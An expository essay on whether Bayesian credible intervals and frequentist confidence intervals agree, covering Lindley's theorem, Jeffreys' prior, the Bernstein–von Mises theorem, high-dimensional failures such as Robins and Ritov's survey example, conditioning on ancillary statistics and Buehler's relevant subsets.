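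A prior can also give intervals with their stated coverage for the parameters themselves but not for a quantity calculated from them. Buehler gives a sufficient condition, from joint work with R. B. Hora, for the coverage to hold for such a quantity. If two parameter values give the same value of the quantity, they must still do so after any of the model's transformations is applied to both. The mean of a normal distribution meets this condition, because two normal distributions with equal means still have equal means after a change of units. The sum of squares of several means does not, because the pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have a sum of squares of 1, but adding 1 to the first member of each changes the sums to 4 and 2.

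A flat prior can give exact coverage for each parameter but very poor coverage for a function of them. Suppose someone measures 50 quantities once each, with errors of standard deviation 1 and a flat prior on every true value. The credible interval for each quantity has exact coverage. If the squares of the true values add up to 50, the squares of the readings will add up to about 100, because each error adds 1 on average. To estimate the true sum, we should subtract 1 for each quantity, but the posterior mean adds another 1 for each, giving about 150. Dawid reports a 95% credible interval of 109 to 196 for the sum, whereas the interval based directly on the distribution of the readings' sum of squares is 21 to 89. The Bayesian interval would almost never contain the true sum of 50.

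A prior that gives exact coverage can still lead to an inconsistency. Under the prior 1/σ, the posterior for μ/σ has correct bounds and depends on the data only through the ratio of the sample mean to the sample standard deviation. But a Bayesian who saw only that ratio could not reach the same posterior from any prior on μ/σ, although one would expect the two analyses to agree. This follows from Lindley's theorem, because the reduced problem is not a location problem. Dawid, Stone and Zidek named this the marginalization paradox in 1973.

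### Are consistency and calibration the same requirement?

Podobnik and Živko see Lindley's theorem as reconciling the two schools. They argue that a Bayesian who insists on logical consistency and a frequentist who insists on correct long-run rates must arrive at the same distribution for the parameter. They assume that the analyst knows the exact form of the model but nothing beforehand about the parameter's value, and that the model has a continuous symmetry, such as staying the same when any amount a is added to both the reading and the parameter.

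Podobnik and Živko begin without a prior, because they think that no probability distribution can represent total ignorance. They reason that two independent measurements should lead to the same conclusion in either order. From this they deduce that the distribution for θ after one measurement is proportional to the likelihood multiplied by some function π(θ), which they call a consistency factor. It takes the prior's place in the formula, but they say that it need not integrate to 1 and that nobody should draw conclusions from it alone.

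The symmetry then determines the factor. An analyst who adds a to every reading faces the same problem as before, and so must use the same factor up to a constant. For a location parameter μ this means

$$\pi(\mu + a) = k(a)\,\pi(\mu)$$

The solutions are proportional to exp(−qμ) for some constant q, and the corresponding factors for a scale parameter σ are σ to the power −(q + 1). To find q, suppose that μ and σ are both unknown. The analyst can work out σ first and then μ given σ, or the reverse, and the results agree only if q is zero. The factor is then flat for μ and 1/σ for σ. These are also the factors that satisfy the derivative condition, so the consistent distribution is calibrated. Conversely, Lindley's theorem implies that a calibrated distribution of this form must come from a location problem, which has the symmetry.

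Podobnik and Živko (2008), in *On Probabilistic Parametric Inference*, still advocate a reconciliation like this. One kind of Bayesian and one kind of frequentist do provably agree in a class of problems that includes many textbook cases. But the argument doesn't cover a Bayesian who knows something about the parameter, like the clinic that has learned how its patients' blood sugar varies.

Podobnik and Živko themselves list problems in which the argument fails. Counts, as in the one-ball urns, have no continuous symmetry. Known limits on a parameter also break the symmetry. Suppose physicists know that a particle's average lifetime is between 3 and 8 picoseconds, and one particle decays after 5. Without the limits, the posterior puts 19% of its probability below 3 and 47% above 8. The standard Bayesian response is to cut off those parts and rescale the rest, but Podobnik and Živko show that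 this conflicts with their consistency requirement. With ten decays that average 5 picoseconds, the parts outside the limits shrink to 3% and 10%. In all such cases, they recommend collecting more data.

Their last example is the shape parameter θ of the Weibull distribution, a common model for failure times. With times measured in units of the known scale, F(x; θ) = 1 − exp(−x^θ), which decreases with θ when x < 1 and increases when x > 1, so the derivative condition has no solution. They concede more than they need to here, because the model does have a continuous symmetry. Raising x to the power a and dividing θ by a leaves the family unchanged.

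The prior 1/θ gives posterior bounds with their stated coverage at every θ. The quantity x^θ has the same distribution whatever θ is, and it exceeds 1 exactly when x does. Given x > 1, x^θ therefore follows that distribution restricted to values above 1, and its posterior under the prior 1/θ matches this restricted distribution exactly. The same holds for x below 1. The derivative condition misses this case because it assumes that larger values of x always shift the posterior in the same direction.

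A more serious problem arises even for the normal mean, where all the assumptions hold. Podobnik and Živko say that the analyst may report the shortest interval, the central one, or any other interval with the stated posterior probability. Suppose the analyst has a flat prior and one reading x, with errors of standard deviation 1. If x is positive, the analyst says that the mean exceeds x, and if x is negative, that the mean is below x. The posterior is a bell curve centred at x, so each statement has a posterior probability of 50%.

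If the mean is 0, the rule is never right, because it always guesses that the mean lies on the side of x away from zero. If the mean is 1, the rule is right only when x falls between 0 and 1, which happens 34% of the time. The rate rises towards 50% as the mean moves away from zero but never reaches it. The opposite rule, which guesses that the mean lies on the zero side of x, also always has a 50% posterior probability of being right, but it is right 100% of the time when the mean is 0 and 66% of the time when the mean is 1.

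The proof of calibration assumes that the posterior probability below the interval is the same for every reading. The sign rule violates this assumption, since it leaves 50% below the interval when x is positive and nothing when x is negative. Exact coverage therefore holds for only some ways of choosing intervals from the posterior, although a Bayesian assigns the interval 50% probability under all of them. Scientists do something similar to the sign rule when they report a lower limit for an apparent increase and an upper limit for an apparent decrease. If they use 95% limits, the limits are correct 90% of the time when the true change is zero.

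A Bayesian can answer that zero is only one of many possible means. If the means are spread evenly between −100 and 100, the sign rule is right 49.6% of the time, and if they are spread evenly between −10 and 10, 46%. This defence is reasonable where large effects are as common as the flat prior implies, but weak in fields where most true effects are close to zero. Frequentists who read the confidence distribution as probabilities for θ would make the same mistake, since it is the same bell curve as the posterior.

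### Is a posterior only approximate confidence?

Fraser argues that if posteriors and confidence agree only for location models, Lindley's theorem counts against Bayesian methods as much as against Fisher's. Bayes' theorem combines two distributions into a third, which describes real frequencies if both inputs do. When the statistician invents the prior, Fraser argues, the calculation cannot produce probabilities, and the posterior is at best "quick and dirty" confidence, meaning that it is easy to compute but only approximately right.

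Fraser (2011), in *Rejoinder to "Is Bayes Posterior just Quick and Dirty Confidence?"*, bases this charge on Neyman's point that only confidence bounds keep their stated rate over any mixture of problems. The main example comes from particle physics, where a signal can't be below a known background. In a simplified version, a reading is normal with mean θ and standard deviation 1, and θ is at least 0. A flat prior on the allowed values gives a posterior entirely above 0, so every lower bound is above 0 and is always wrong when θ is exactly 0, whatever its stated rate. The 50% lower bound is right about 38% of the time when θ is 1 and 49% of the time when θ is 2. Confidence bounds keep their stated rate at every θ, but after a reading of −1, the confidence distribution puts 84% of its weight on negative values of θ, which are impossible.

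Robert (2011), in *Discussion of "Is Bayes Posterior just Quick and Dirty Confidence?"*, replies that credible intervals were never supposed to have frequentist coverage. They are statements about the parameter given the observed data, and readings that nobody observed are irrelevant to them. Robert calls the agreement in location models "a coincidence on which one should not build sand castles". In the physics example, he is glad that the posterior respects the limit on θ.

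This reply is convincing for a prior that someone really believes. It is weaker for default priors, which statisticians choose by a formula when they have no particular beliefs. The flat prior on a decay rate represents nobody's beliefs, and its 90% intervals contain the true value 69% of the time at every τ. The flat prior in the physics example is also a strange one for a Bayesian to hold, because it gives zero probability to θ = 0, the possibility that there is no new particle, which the experiment is meant to investigate. A physicist who took that possibility seriously would put some prior probability on exactly 0, and the lower bound could then be 0 too.

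Confidence has its own weakness, which is that a rule can have exact coverage while ignoring the data. Zhang (2011), in *Discussion of "Is Bayes Posterior just Quick and Dirty Confidence?"*, gives the example of a rule that randomly reports every possible value of θ 95% of the time and no values the other 5%, so its coverage is exactly 95%. Fisher's recipe is much better, but it can still be wasteful because it tests each value of θ without reference to the alternatives.

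In Zhang's example, θ is either 0 or 1. Readings have mean 0 and standard deviation 10 if θ is 0, and mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 if θ is 1. The 95% region from Fisher's recipe includes 0 when the reading is within 19.6 of 0, and includes 1 when the reading is between 0.80 and 1.20. If θ is 1, the region contains both values 95% of the time, although a reading of 1 is about 100 times as probable under θ = 1 as under θ = 0. A better rule excludes 0 for readings between 0.80 and 1.20 and, to compensate, includes it for readings up to 21.2 from 0. Coverage is still 95% for both values of θ, and the region never contains both. A Bayesian analysis makes this comparison between the two values automatically, because it uses the likelihood.

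Wasserman (2011), in *Frasian Inference*, sides with Fraser and adds worse cases. When the unknown is a distribution function instead of one number, the usual Bayesian band around the estimate has a worst-case coverage of zero. But Wasserman also suggests using prior opinions inside procedures whose guarantee does not depend on them. Someone who tests 100 hypotheses and wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm can divide that 5% unequally, giving more to the hypotheses that looked promising beforehand. The tests are then more likely to find real effects if the opinions were right, and the chance of any false alarm is still at most 5% if the opinions were wrong.

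Robert and Fraser disagree more about how to interpret the numbers than about the numbers themselves. Robert points out that Bayesian and frequentist coverage statements for intervals usually differ only a little, and that the difference shrinks as the sample grows.

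## Does more data bring Bayesian and frequentist intervals together?

Robert's point that credible and confidence intervals draw together as the sample grows rests on the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. (Its second name is that of Richard von Mises, the frequency theorist.) The theorem concerns the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂, which is the parameter value that gives the observed data the highest probability. In large samples, θ̂ varies around the true θ in a bell curve with standard deviation

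$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,i(\theta)}}$$

Here n is the number of independent observations, and i(θ), the Fisher information, measures how well one observation distinguishes θ from nearby values. Under the theorem's conditions, the posterior is also close to a bell curve, centred at θ̂ with the same standard deviation. A 95% credible interval then has coverage of about 95%. Freedman (1999) says in *On the Bernstein–von Mises Theorem with Infinite-Dimensional Parameters* that each school can then use the other's intervals.

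The conditions are that the number of parameters stays fixed as n grows, the distribution of the data changes smoothly with θ, the model is correct, and the prior density is continuous and positive around the true value. The true value must also lie inside the allowed range, not at its edge. In the particle physics example, a signal of exactly 0 is at that edge, so taking more readings never fixes the flat prior's lower bounds.

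### Why the prior washes out

The logarithm of the posterior is the logarithm of the prior plus n terms from the data, one per observation, plus a constant. The sum of n terms grows with n while the prior stays the same. Near θ̂, the result is

$$p(\theta \mid x) \propto \pi(\theta)\,\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\,n\,i(\hat\theta)\,(\theta-\hat\theta)^2\right)$$

The exponential is negligible outside a range whose width is proportional to 1/√n, and a continuous prior is nearly constant over a range that narrow. Savage's potato argument works the same way, except that he assumed a precise reading, whereas the theorem relies on many readings.

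In the blood-sugar clinic example, the prior has the same weight as one extra reading equal to the clinic's average. For the patient three standard deviations from that average, the 95% credible interval's coverage rises from 41% with one reading to 86% with ten and 94% with a hundred.

The 94% coverage reflects larger errors on each side that partly cancel. With a hundred readings, the whole interval lies on the clinic's side of the true level 4.7% of the time and on the far side 1.2% of the time, when both should be 2.5%. A one-sided 95% limit on the far side of the patient's level is right only 91.2% of the time. With 400 readings it is right 93.3% of the time, so four times the data roughly halves the shortfall. This matches the 1/√n rate at which the error in one-sided limits shrinks under an arbitrary prior.

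### Jeffreys' prior

A better prior removes this error. Welch and Peers (1963), in *On Formulae for Confidence Points Based on Integrals of Weighted Likelihoods*, took the posterior probability below the true θ, which should be evenly spread between 0 and 1 over repeated samples, and converted it to a quantity z that should follow the standard normal distribution. For a prior π, they found that z is normal with standard deviation 1, apart from errors of order 1/n, but that its mean is

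$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\left(\frac{i'(\theta)}{2\,i(\theta)^{3/2}} - \frac{(\log \pi)'(\theta)}{\sqrt{i(\theta)}}\right)$$

For the clinic's patient, i is 1 and the slope of log π is −3, so with a hundred readings the mean of z is 0.3. A 95% upper limit is above the true value when z is below 1.645, which happens about 91% of the time, matching the direct calculation.

The mean is zero at every θ only if π is proportional to the square root of i(θ). This is Jeffreys' prior, which Harold Jeffreys had proposed for a different reason, that it gives the same answer whatever scale one uses for the parameter. With this prior, the error in one-sided limits shrinks like 1/n, so a hundred times as much data cuts the error by a factor of about 100, compared with about 10 for another prior.

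Malay Ghosh gives an intuitive explanation in a comment on Brown, Cai and DasGupta's *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (2001). If the parameter is measured on a scale where the Fisher information is constant, θ̂ has the same spread everywhere, so the parameter is approximately a location parameter, for which a flat prior matches. Converting back to the original scale turns the flat prior into Jeffreys' prior, the square root of i(θ). The priors that matched exactly for the normal mean and the particle's lifetime are both Jeffreys' priors.

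Welch and Peers also tried to remove the error of order 1/n. No single prior can do so unless the slope of the log-likelihood has the same skewness at every θ. They got further by letting the weights depend on the confidence level, though a person's beliefs about θ could not depend on it. They insisted that their weights were a mathematical device and could not be interpreted as probabilities.

### A proportion from twenty trials

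Counts complicate this because they take only whole-number values. Suppose someone observes x successes in n trials and wants a 95% interval for the underlying proportion p. The textbook Wald interval applies the bell-curve approximation directly, giving p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ = x/n is the observed share.

The Jeffreys interval is the central credible interval from Jeffreys' prior, which here is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)). The upper end of Clopper and Pearson's "exact" interval is the value of p at which x or fewer successes have a probability of 2.5%, and the lower end is the value at which x or more successes have that probability. For 2 successes in 20 trials, the intervals are −0.03 to 0.23 (Wald), 0.02 to 0.28 (Jeffreys) and 0.01 to 0.32 (exact). The table gives their coverage with 20 trials.

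| True proportion | Wald | Jeffreys | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 98% | 98% |
| 10% | 88% | 96% | 99% |
| 20% | 92% | 96% | 98% |
| 30% | 95% | 95% | 98% |
| 50% | 96% | 96% | 96% |

The Wald interval does badly at 5% because 36% of samples have no successes, and the interval then shrinks to the single point 0. More data do not reliably fix this. Brown and colleagues report that when p is 0.005, coverage climbs to 94.5% at 591 trials and falls to 79.2% at 592. The drop comes from samples with exactly one success, which make up about 15% of the total. At 592 trials, the interval for one success ends just short of 0.005, so it misses the true value in all of those samples.

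The coverage of the Jeffreys interval also jumps, though less. With 20 trials, it is only about 90% when p is 12%, just above the upper end of the interval for no successes. For samples of up to 40, Brown and colleagues recommend either the Jeffreys interval or a similar frequentist interval due to Edwin Wilson. They call the exact interval "wastefully conservative".

Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta object, in another comment on that paper, that a method with a stated rate of 95% should err on the high side if it errs at all. They show that improved exact intervals guarantee at least 95% coverage at every p and, with 25 trials, are on average at most 0.025 wider than the Jeffreys interval, so the guarantee adds little width. If the rate only needs to be right on average over many different proportions, the Jeffreys interval is about as good as any, since its average coverage is very close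 to 95% even in small samples.

The exact and Jeffreys intervals are also closely related. A Bayesian would get the exact interval's upper end by adding one imaginary success to the data, and its lower end by adding one imaginary failure. Jeffreys' prior adds half a success and half a failure for both ends.

### A hundred means and one sum of squares

Jeffreys' prior loses its advantage when there are several parameters. Reid notes in *Distributions for Parameters* that one prior rarely gives calibrated limits for every quantity an analyst might calculate from the parameters. Charles Stein published the standard example in 1959, and it is the problem behind the sum of 50 squares that Dawid discusses.

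Suppose 100 unknown quantities have squares that add up to 100, and each is measured once with errors of standard deviation 1. Jeffreys' prior is flat for all of them. As in Dawid's version, the measurement errors and the flat prior each add about 1 per quantity, so the posterior for the sum of squares centres near 100 + 100 + 100 = 300. Its variance is the sum of 4y² + 2 over the readings y, or about 4 × 200 + 2 × 100 = 1,000, so its standard deviation is about 32. The true value of 100 is more than six standard deviations below the posterior's centre.

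The Bernstein–von Mises theorem does apply if the same 100 quantities are measured repeatedly, but the coverage of a 95% credible interval approaches 95% slowly. With n readings of each quantity, the posterior's centre is too high by 200/n, and its standard deviation is about 20/√n. With 100 readings of each, 10,000 in all, the error in the centre equals the standard deviation, and coverage is about 83%. With 400 readings of each, coverage is about 92%.

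A hierarchical prior solves the problem without more data. Suppose the 100 true values follow a bell curve around zero with an unknown variance. As at the clinic, an average square of about 2 in the readings gives an estimated variance of about 1 for the true values, so each posterior is centred on half the reading, with variance one half. The posterior mean of the sum of the squared true values is about 200/4 + 100/2 = 100, which is right. When uncertainty about the variance is included, the posterior standard deviation is about 24. This matches the standard error of the usual frequentist estimate, which subtracts 100 from the sum of the squared readings.

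The hierarchical prior works for this sum but can fail for others. Suppose the first 50 quantities each have a square of 2, the other 50 are zero, and the analyst wants only the sum of squares for the first 50. Under the same prior, the posterior for that sum is centered near 62, with a standard deviation of about 17, but the true sum is 100. If the analyst knows beforehand that this is the sum they want, they can fix the problem by giving the first 50 quantities their own prior variance.

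Ritov, Bickel and colleagues (2014), in *The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models*, work out the general version, a prior that reproduces the frequentist estimate and whose variances depend on each quantity's weight in the target sum. They point out that such a prior cannot express anyone's beliefs about the quantities, because it changes with the target, and that it is likely to do badly on other targets. A frequentist can use a different estimator for each target, but a Bayesian who wants one posterior for all purposes cannot.

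### Infinitely many parameters

An unknown curve, such as temperature over a day, takes infinitely many parameters β₁, β₂, β₃ and so on to describe exactly. Freedman studied the simplest case, in which each β is observed with an error of variance 1/n, where n acts as the sample size. The prior for the i-th β is normal with mean 0 and variance 1/i², so later βs are probably small. For any fixed number of βs, the posterior and frequentist distributions still converge to each other as n grows.

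More data doesn't bring the intervals together for the whole list of β's. Freedman looked at the total squared distance between the β's and their Bayesian estimates, which determines the radius of a credible region around the estimates. A frequentist, who holds the β's fixed, gets a smaller variance for this distance than a Bayesian does. With these priors it is seven eighths as large, and the other eighth of the Bayesian variance appears as an offset that depends on the particular β's.

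A 95% region has coverage of about 96% if the offset is zero and about 84% if the offset is two of its standard deviations in the direction that lowers coverage. For a fixed list of βs, the offset keeps changing as n grows, and for almost every list drawn from the prior it eventually exceeds any bound in both directions. Coverage averaged over the prior is still 95% at every n, by the theorem on average coverage.

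Those figures assume that the prior is right. If the prior gets the scale wrong, coverage is much lower, and more data reduce it further. If the square of each β is 2/i², twice the variance in the prior, the 95% region contains the true list less than half the time at n = 100 and practically never at n = 10,000. More data allow the analyst to estimate more of the βs, but the prior always determines the estimates of the remaining ones, and their errors add up while the region shrinks. Freedman advises that anyone who wants coverage in such a problem has to calculate it.

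Later work has studied some cases between one parameter and infinitely many. Ghosal reports in *Bayesian methods for high dimensional models* that, for several kinds of regression, the theorem still holds when the number of parameters grows with the sample, as long as that number stays much smaller than the sample size. Bickel and Kleijn (2012), in *The Semiparametric Bernstein–von Mises Theorem*, give conditions under which it holds for one parameter of interest even when the rest of the model is infinite-dimensional. Ritov and colleagues interpret such results as requiring the infinite-dimensional part to be very smooth.

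Ritov and colleagues also show what can go wrong without this. They added noise to a 367 by 300 pixel grey-scale image and estimated the original with a prior that treated the pixels as independent draws from one bell curve. The estimate looked much cleaner than the noisy image. They then calculated a weighted sum of the pixels, taking the weights from an unrelated picture of a spine. Over 1,000 simulations, the typical error of this sum was 1.04 with the noisy pixels and 19.01 with the estimated ones.

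The prior pulls every pixel a little towards the average, and the sum is accurate only if those small errors cancel. They would cancel if the pixels really were independent draws, but both pictures have large light and dark areas that happened to overlap, so the errors accumulated.

### Data that say little about most parameters

Robins and Ritov (1997), in *Toward a curse of dimensionality appropriate (CODA) asymptotic theory for semi-parametric models*, constructed a problem in which a simple frequentist method succeeds and many Bayesian ones fail. The problem can be pictured as a survey that asks a yes-or-no question, with so many characteristics recorded for each person that no two people are alike. A biased coin decides whether each person is asked, and the statistician knows the coin's bias, which depends on the person's characteristics.

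Suppose half the population has a 90% chance of being asked and would say yes 70% of the time, while the other half has a 10% chance and would say yes 30% of the time. The true share of yes answers is 50%, but among those who answer it is 66%, because most of them come from the first half. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, standard in survey sampling, corrects for this by dividing each yes by that person's chance of being asked and averaging over everyone, with those the interviewer skipped counted as zero. This gives 50% on average. With 1,000 people, its 95% interval extends about 8 percentage points either side of the estimate.

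If a Bayesian's prior for how people answer doesn't depend on the coins, the coins' biases cancel from the posterior, because they are known constants that multiply the likelihood by a fixed number. If the prior also says that people's chances of saying yes vary around a common unknown average, the posterior for the population's share centres on 66%, give or take 4 points. With 100,000 people, it still centres on 66%, which is wrong, but the margin shrinks to 0.4 points.

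Robins and Ritov proved that, in general, no method that ignores the coins can produce 95% intervals that both shrink as the samples grow and are right at least 95% of the time over all the trials a statistician analyses in a lifetime. Intervals that use the coins can do both, though a strict guarantee makes them wide. The simple formula in *Robins and Wasserman Respond to a Nobel Prize Winner* (2012) gives plus or minus 43 points for 1,000 people and about 4 points for 100,000 if the smallest chance of being asked is 10%.

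Bayesians have proposed several solutions. One is to assume that similar people answer similarly, so that the people who were asked provide information about those who weren't. Robins and Wasserman reply that with thousands of characteristics, hardly anyone is similar to anyone else, and the assumption would have to be so strong that it would bias the estimate. The economist Christopher Sims, the Nobel laureate in their title, suggested replacing each person's data with the weighted answer that Horvitz and Thompson average, then modelling those weighted answers. This works, but it discards data, which Robins and Wasserman find odd for a Bayesian to do.

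The remaining option is a prior in which the chance of saying yes depends on the chance of being asked. Ritov and colleagues construct such a prior that closely reproduces the Horvitz–Thompson estimate, but show that the same prior fails for other targets, such as the share of yes answers among people with a high chance of being asked. Robins and Wasserman call this approach "frequentist pursuit" and ask why anyone should bother with it when the frequentist answer is available directly.

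Robins and Wasserman are too harsh on the simplest version. A Bayesian who merely allows the two halves to differ will estimate 70% for one and 30% for the other, and so 50% overall, give or take 7 points, which is slightly better than Horvitz–Thompson. Surveyors often have reasons for asking some people more than others, so a prior that allows for a connection between the chance of being asked and the answer is hardly artificial. The improved frequentist estimator they recommend also includes the chance of being asked among its predictors. Their objection is stronger when a Bayesian sincerely believes the coins are unrelated to the answers. That belief causes the failure, and a Bayesian who holds it will see no need for a remedy.

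*On that example of Robins and Ritov* (2022) tries to keep the independent prior. It simulates new answers from the posterior, applies the known coin probabilities to them, and arrives at nearly the Horvitz–Thompson estimate. It argues that the population's share is not a parameter of the model, so connecting it to the model always takes outside information about the sampling. But the result is not the posterior mean of the population's share under that prior, and it is close to Horvitz–Thompson only if the prior for each type of person is wide. The estimate also comes with no interval whose coverage can be checked.

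None of this contradicts the theorem on average coverage. Ritov and colleagues prove that if a frequentist estimator is accurate whatever the true parameter value, then the posterior is equally accurate for a set of parameter values with prior probability 1. But that set can leave out a lot. Using a hierarchical normal prior for k numbers, they calculate the probability that the average fourth power of the numbers' deviations from their mean is less than 2.5 times the square of their variance. Evenly spread numbers, with a ratio of 1.8, would satisfy this. The prior probability is 82% for 5 numbers, 27% for 50 and 0.25% for 500. With 500 parameters, an analyst who picks a normal prior for convenience is therefore also assuming, with near certainty, that the ratio is at least 2.5, which they probably never considered.

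## Is a correct long-run rate enough for the case at hand?

Bayesians object that a rule can have exactly the right coverage and still be clearly wrong about the data set at hand.

Suppose each reading is equally likely to fall anywhere within half a unit of the unknown θ. Someone takes two readings and reports the interval between them. The interval contains θ if the readings fall on opposite sides of θ, which happens half the time whatever the value of θ, so this is an exact 50% confidence interval.

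If the readings are 3.0 and 3.8, however, θ must lie between 3.3 and 3.5 because it is within 0.5 of both, so the interval is certain to contain it. If they are 3.0 and 3.1, θ could be anywhere from 2.6 to 3.5, and the interval takes up only a ninth of that range.

In general, the rate depends on the distance r between the readings. Given r, the lower reading is equally likely to be anywhere from θ − ½ to θ + ½ − r, a stretch of length 1 − r. The interval contains θ when the lower reading is less than r below it. So, for r up to ½,

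$$P_\theta(\text{interval contains } \theta \mid r) = \frac{r}{1-r}$$

When the two observations differ by r, the interval between them contains θ with probability r/(1 − r), which is 11% when r is 0.1 and reaches 100% when r is 0.5. A quarter of all pairs differ by more than 0.5, and their intervals always contain θ. The intervals from the other pairs contain θ a third of the time, so the unconditional coverage is 50%. The r/(1 − r) figure is the conditional coverage, which counts only data sets that share some feature with the observed one, in this case the difference r. A Bayesian with a flat prior gets the conditional figure automatically, because the posterior is uniform over the possible values of θ.

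*Epistemic confidence, the Dutch Book and relevant subsets* (Pawitan, Lee and Lee, 2021) gives a whole-number example in which each reading is θ − 1, θ or θ + 1 with equal probability. The interval between two readings, including its ends, contains θ 78% of the time. But after readings of 3 and 5, θ must be 4, so we should be certain that this interval contains it. Frequentists often use such examples to justify Neyman's refusal to apply the percentage to a particular interval.

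### Cox's instruments and de Finetti's inspector

Cox (1958), in *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference*, showed that the best rule by frequentist standards can have the same fault. In the usual telling, a fair coin decides which of two instruments a scientist uses to measure θ, and the scientist knows which one it picked. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1 with the precise instrument and 100 with the crude one. The scientist wants to test whether θ is zero or about 100, with a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting zero. The obvious rule is to reject zero if the reading is more than 1.64 standard deviations above it, which means above 1.64 with the precise instrument and above 164 with the crude one.

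Another rule rejects zero for readings above 5 with the precise instrument and above 128 with the crude one. Its error rate is almost zero with the precise instrument and 10% with the crude one, which average 5%, and it raises the chance of detecting a θ of 100 from 63% to 69%. Confidence intervals can be adjusted in the same way. Reporting x ± 5 with the precise instrument and x ± 164 with the crude one gives 95% coverage overall, with shorter intervals on average than x ± 1.96 and x ± 196.

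A scientist who has just used the crude instrument would then claim 95% confidence in an interval that is right 90% of the time, because the coin could have landed the other way. Cox accepted this if the aim is only a rule with certain long-run properties, but he thought it no good for saying "what we can learn from the data that we have".

De Finetti (1951) gave a cruder example in *Recent Suggestions for the Reconciliation of Theories of Probability*, which responds to Kendall. He imagined a rule that accepts every hundredth item from a production line on which every item is defective. Only 1% of the rule's decisions are wrong, so it satisfies a 1% limit on errors, but every item it accepts is defective.

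A frequentist can reply that this is a bad test, because its result doesn't depend on the items, and that Neyman's theory also requires a high probability of accepting sound ones. But a good test has a milder form of the same problem. Suppose it accepts 99% of sound items and 1% of defective ones, and one item in a hundred is sound. Out of 10,000 items, it accepts 99 sound ones and 99 defective ones, so half of its acceptances are wrong. That share depends on the proportion of sound items, which is a prior probability, and de Finetti argued that limiting it requires some use of Bayes' formula.

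### Which data sets count as similar?

Frequentists can deal with the uniform readings and the two instruments in their own terms. Fisher called a feature of the data an ancillary statistic if its distribution doesn't depend on the parameter. The result of the coin toss and the distance r between the two uniform readings are both ancillary statistics. Cox recommended calculating error rates only over data sets that share the observed value of such a feature. For the uniform readings, this gives the interval extending (1 − r)/4 on either side of their midpoint. It runs from 3.35 to 3.45 after readings of 3.0 and 3.8, and from about 2.83 to 3.28 after 3.0 and 3.1. It is right 50% of the time for every r, and its average length is no greater than that of the original interval.

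Conditioning can leave a test with very little information. In another of Cox's examples, a single reading x lies between −½ and ½ with density 1 + 2θx, where θ is between −1 and 1. The absolute value of x has the same distribution whatever θ is, so conditioning on it leaves only the sign for testing whether θ is zero or positive. If θ were zero, the sign would be positive half the time, so even a reading of 0.49 is weak evidence. Without conditioning, the same reading would be in the top 1% if θ were zero. Cox called the conditional answer curious but reasonable. The likelihood supports this, since no value of θ makes a reading of 0.49 even twice as probable as θ = 0 does.

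Conditioning on different ancillary statistics can also lead to different answers. Suppose heights and weights, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, follow a joint normal distribution with an unknown correlation. Neither the heights alone nor the weights alone carry information about the correlation, so each set is ancillary. A statistician can't condition on both, because together they carry all the information. Suppose the squared heights in a sample of ten people add up to 16 and the squared weights to 4. If the true correlation is zero, conditioning on the heights and estimating the slope of weight on height gives a standard error of 0.25, while conditioning on the weights and estimating the opposite slope gives 0.5. Both slopes estimate the correlation, and the definition of an ancillary statistic doesn't favour either.

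Twenty years later, Cox (1978), in *Foundations of Statistical Inference*, still thought long-run calculations had to be conditional to be relevant to the case at hand, but he saw no satisfactory mathematical formulation of conditioning. Conditioning also doesn't solve de Finetti's problem when the inspector uses a real test, because whether the test accepts an item depends on whether the item is sound, so acceptance is not ancillary.

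### Betting against a confidence interval

In 1959, Buehler proposed a different criterion, based on a betting game. *Negatively Biased Relevant Subsets Induced by the Most-Powerful One-Sided Upper Confidence Limits* (2011) describes a version in which Peter reports intervals and offers bets at the odds implied by their confidence level. Paula sees the same data and decides when to bet and on which side. She looks for a relevant subset, a set of possible data for which the conditional coverage differs from the stated level in the same direction, and by at least some fixed amount, at every parameter value. If she finds one, she makes money in the long run whatever the parameter is. She can do this against the interval between the uniform readings by betting that it misses whenever the readings are close together.

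Peter is safe if his posterior comes from a proper prior and the model is right. If his intervals were right less often than stated on some set of data at every parameter value, they would also be right less often than stated on average over the prior. The theorem on average coverage rules that out. An improper prior does not guarantee this safety, and Paula would beat the sign-of-x rule at every mean, though not by any fixed margin.

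If Buehler's criterion forbade every such advantage, it would also condemn ordinary methods. Take two readings from a normal distribution with unknown mean and standard deviation. The interval between them is the usual 50% Student's t interval for the mean. Among pairs whose average is closer to zero than three quarters of the distance between them, the interval contains the mean more than 60% of the time, whatever the mean and standard deviation. Among the remaining pairs it contains the mean less than 50% of the time, but the shortfall approaches zero as the mean moves away from zero. According to the 2011 history, several statisticians had agreed by the time of Robinson's work in 1979 on the milder requirement that a procedure should have no relevant subset on which it is right too seldom by a fixed margin.

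Some standard procedures have a correct long-run rate but are certain to be wrong for some observations. If x is normal with mean θ and variance 1, and θ cannot be negative, the 95% upper limit x + 1.64 is below zero whenever x is below −1.64. Conditioning on an ancillary statistic doesn't help, because x is the only observation and its distribution depends on θ.

Pawitan and colleagues prove a more encouraging result for one parameter. Under some regularity conditions, there are no relevant subsets if the confidence is based on the full likelihood, as it is for the interval x ± 1.96. If that requires conditioning on an ancillary statistic, the result still holds as long as no larger ancillary statistic exists. This gives a frequentist some justification for being 95% confident in a particular interval.

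The criterion can still miss problems that a user would care about. *Coverage Is Not Ordering* (2026) examines coverage when the measurements being combined disagree strongly, which a user can see at once from the data. Yet the simplest sets of highly discrepant data are not relevant subsets in Buehler's sense, which would require coverage on them to be too low at every possible parameter value. An approximate calculation finds a relevant subset only by grouping data with extremely small disagreement together with data with very large disagreement.

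### The false confidence theorem

Bayesians avoid these troubles by conditioning on all the data, but frequentists can object that the resulting posteriors may often mislead in repeated sampling. In *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) prove that for any true θ, and any levels p and q below 1, there is a false statement to which the posterior gives probability at least p in at least a fraction q of repeated samples. The theorem covers any posterior whose density is bounded for almost all data.

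The proof uses a single reading, errors of standard deviation 1, and a flat prior. The posterior density never exceeds 0.4, so an interval of width 0.1 centred on the true θ has at most 4% of the probability. The false statement that θ lies outside that interval therefore has a probability of at least 96%, whatever the reading. A narrower interval raises that minimum. Confidence distributions with a density have the same property.

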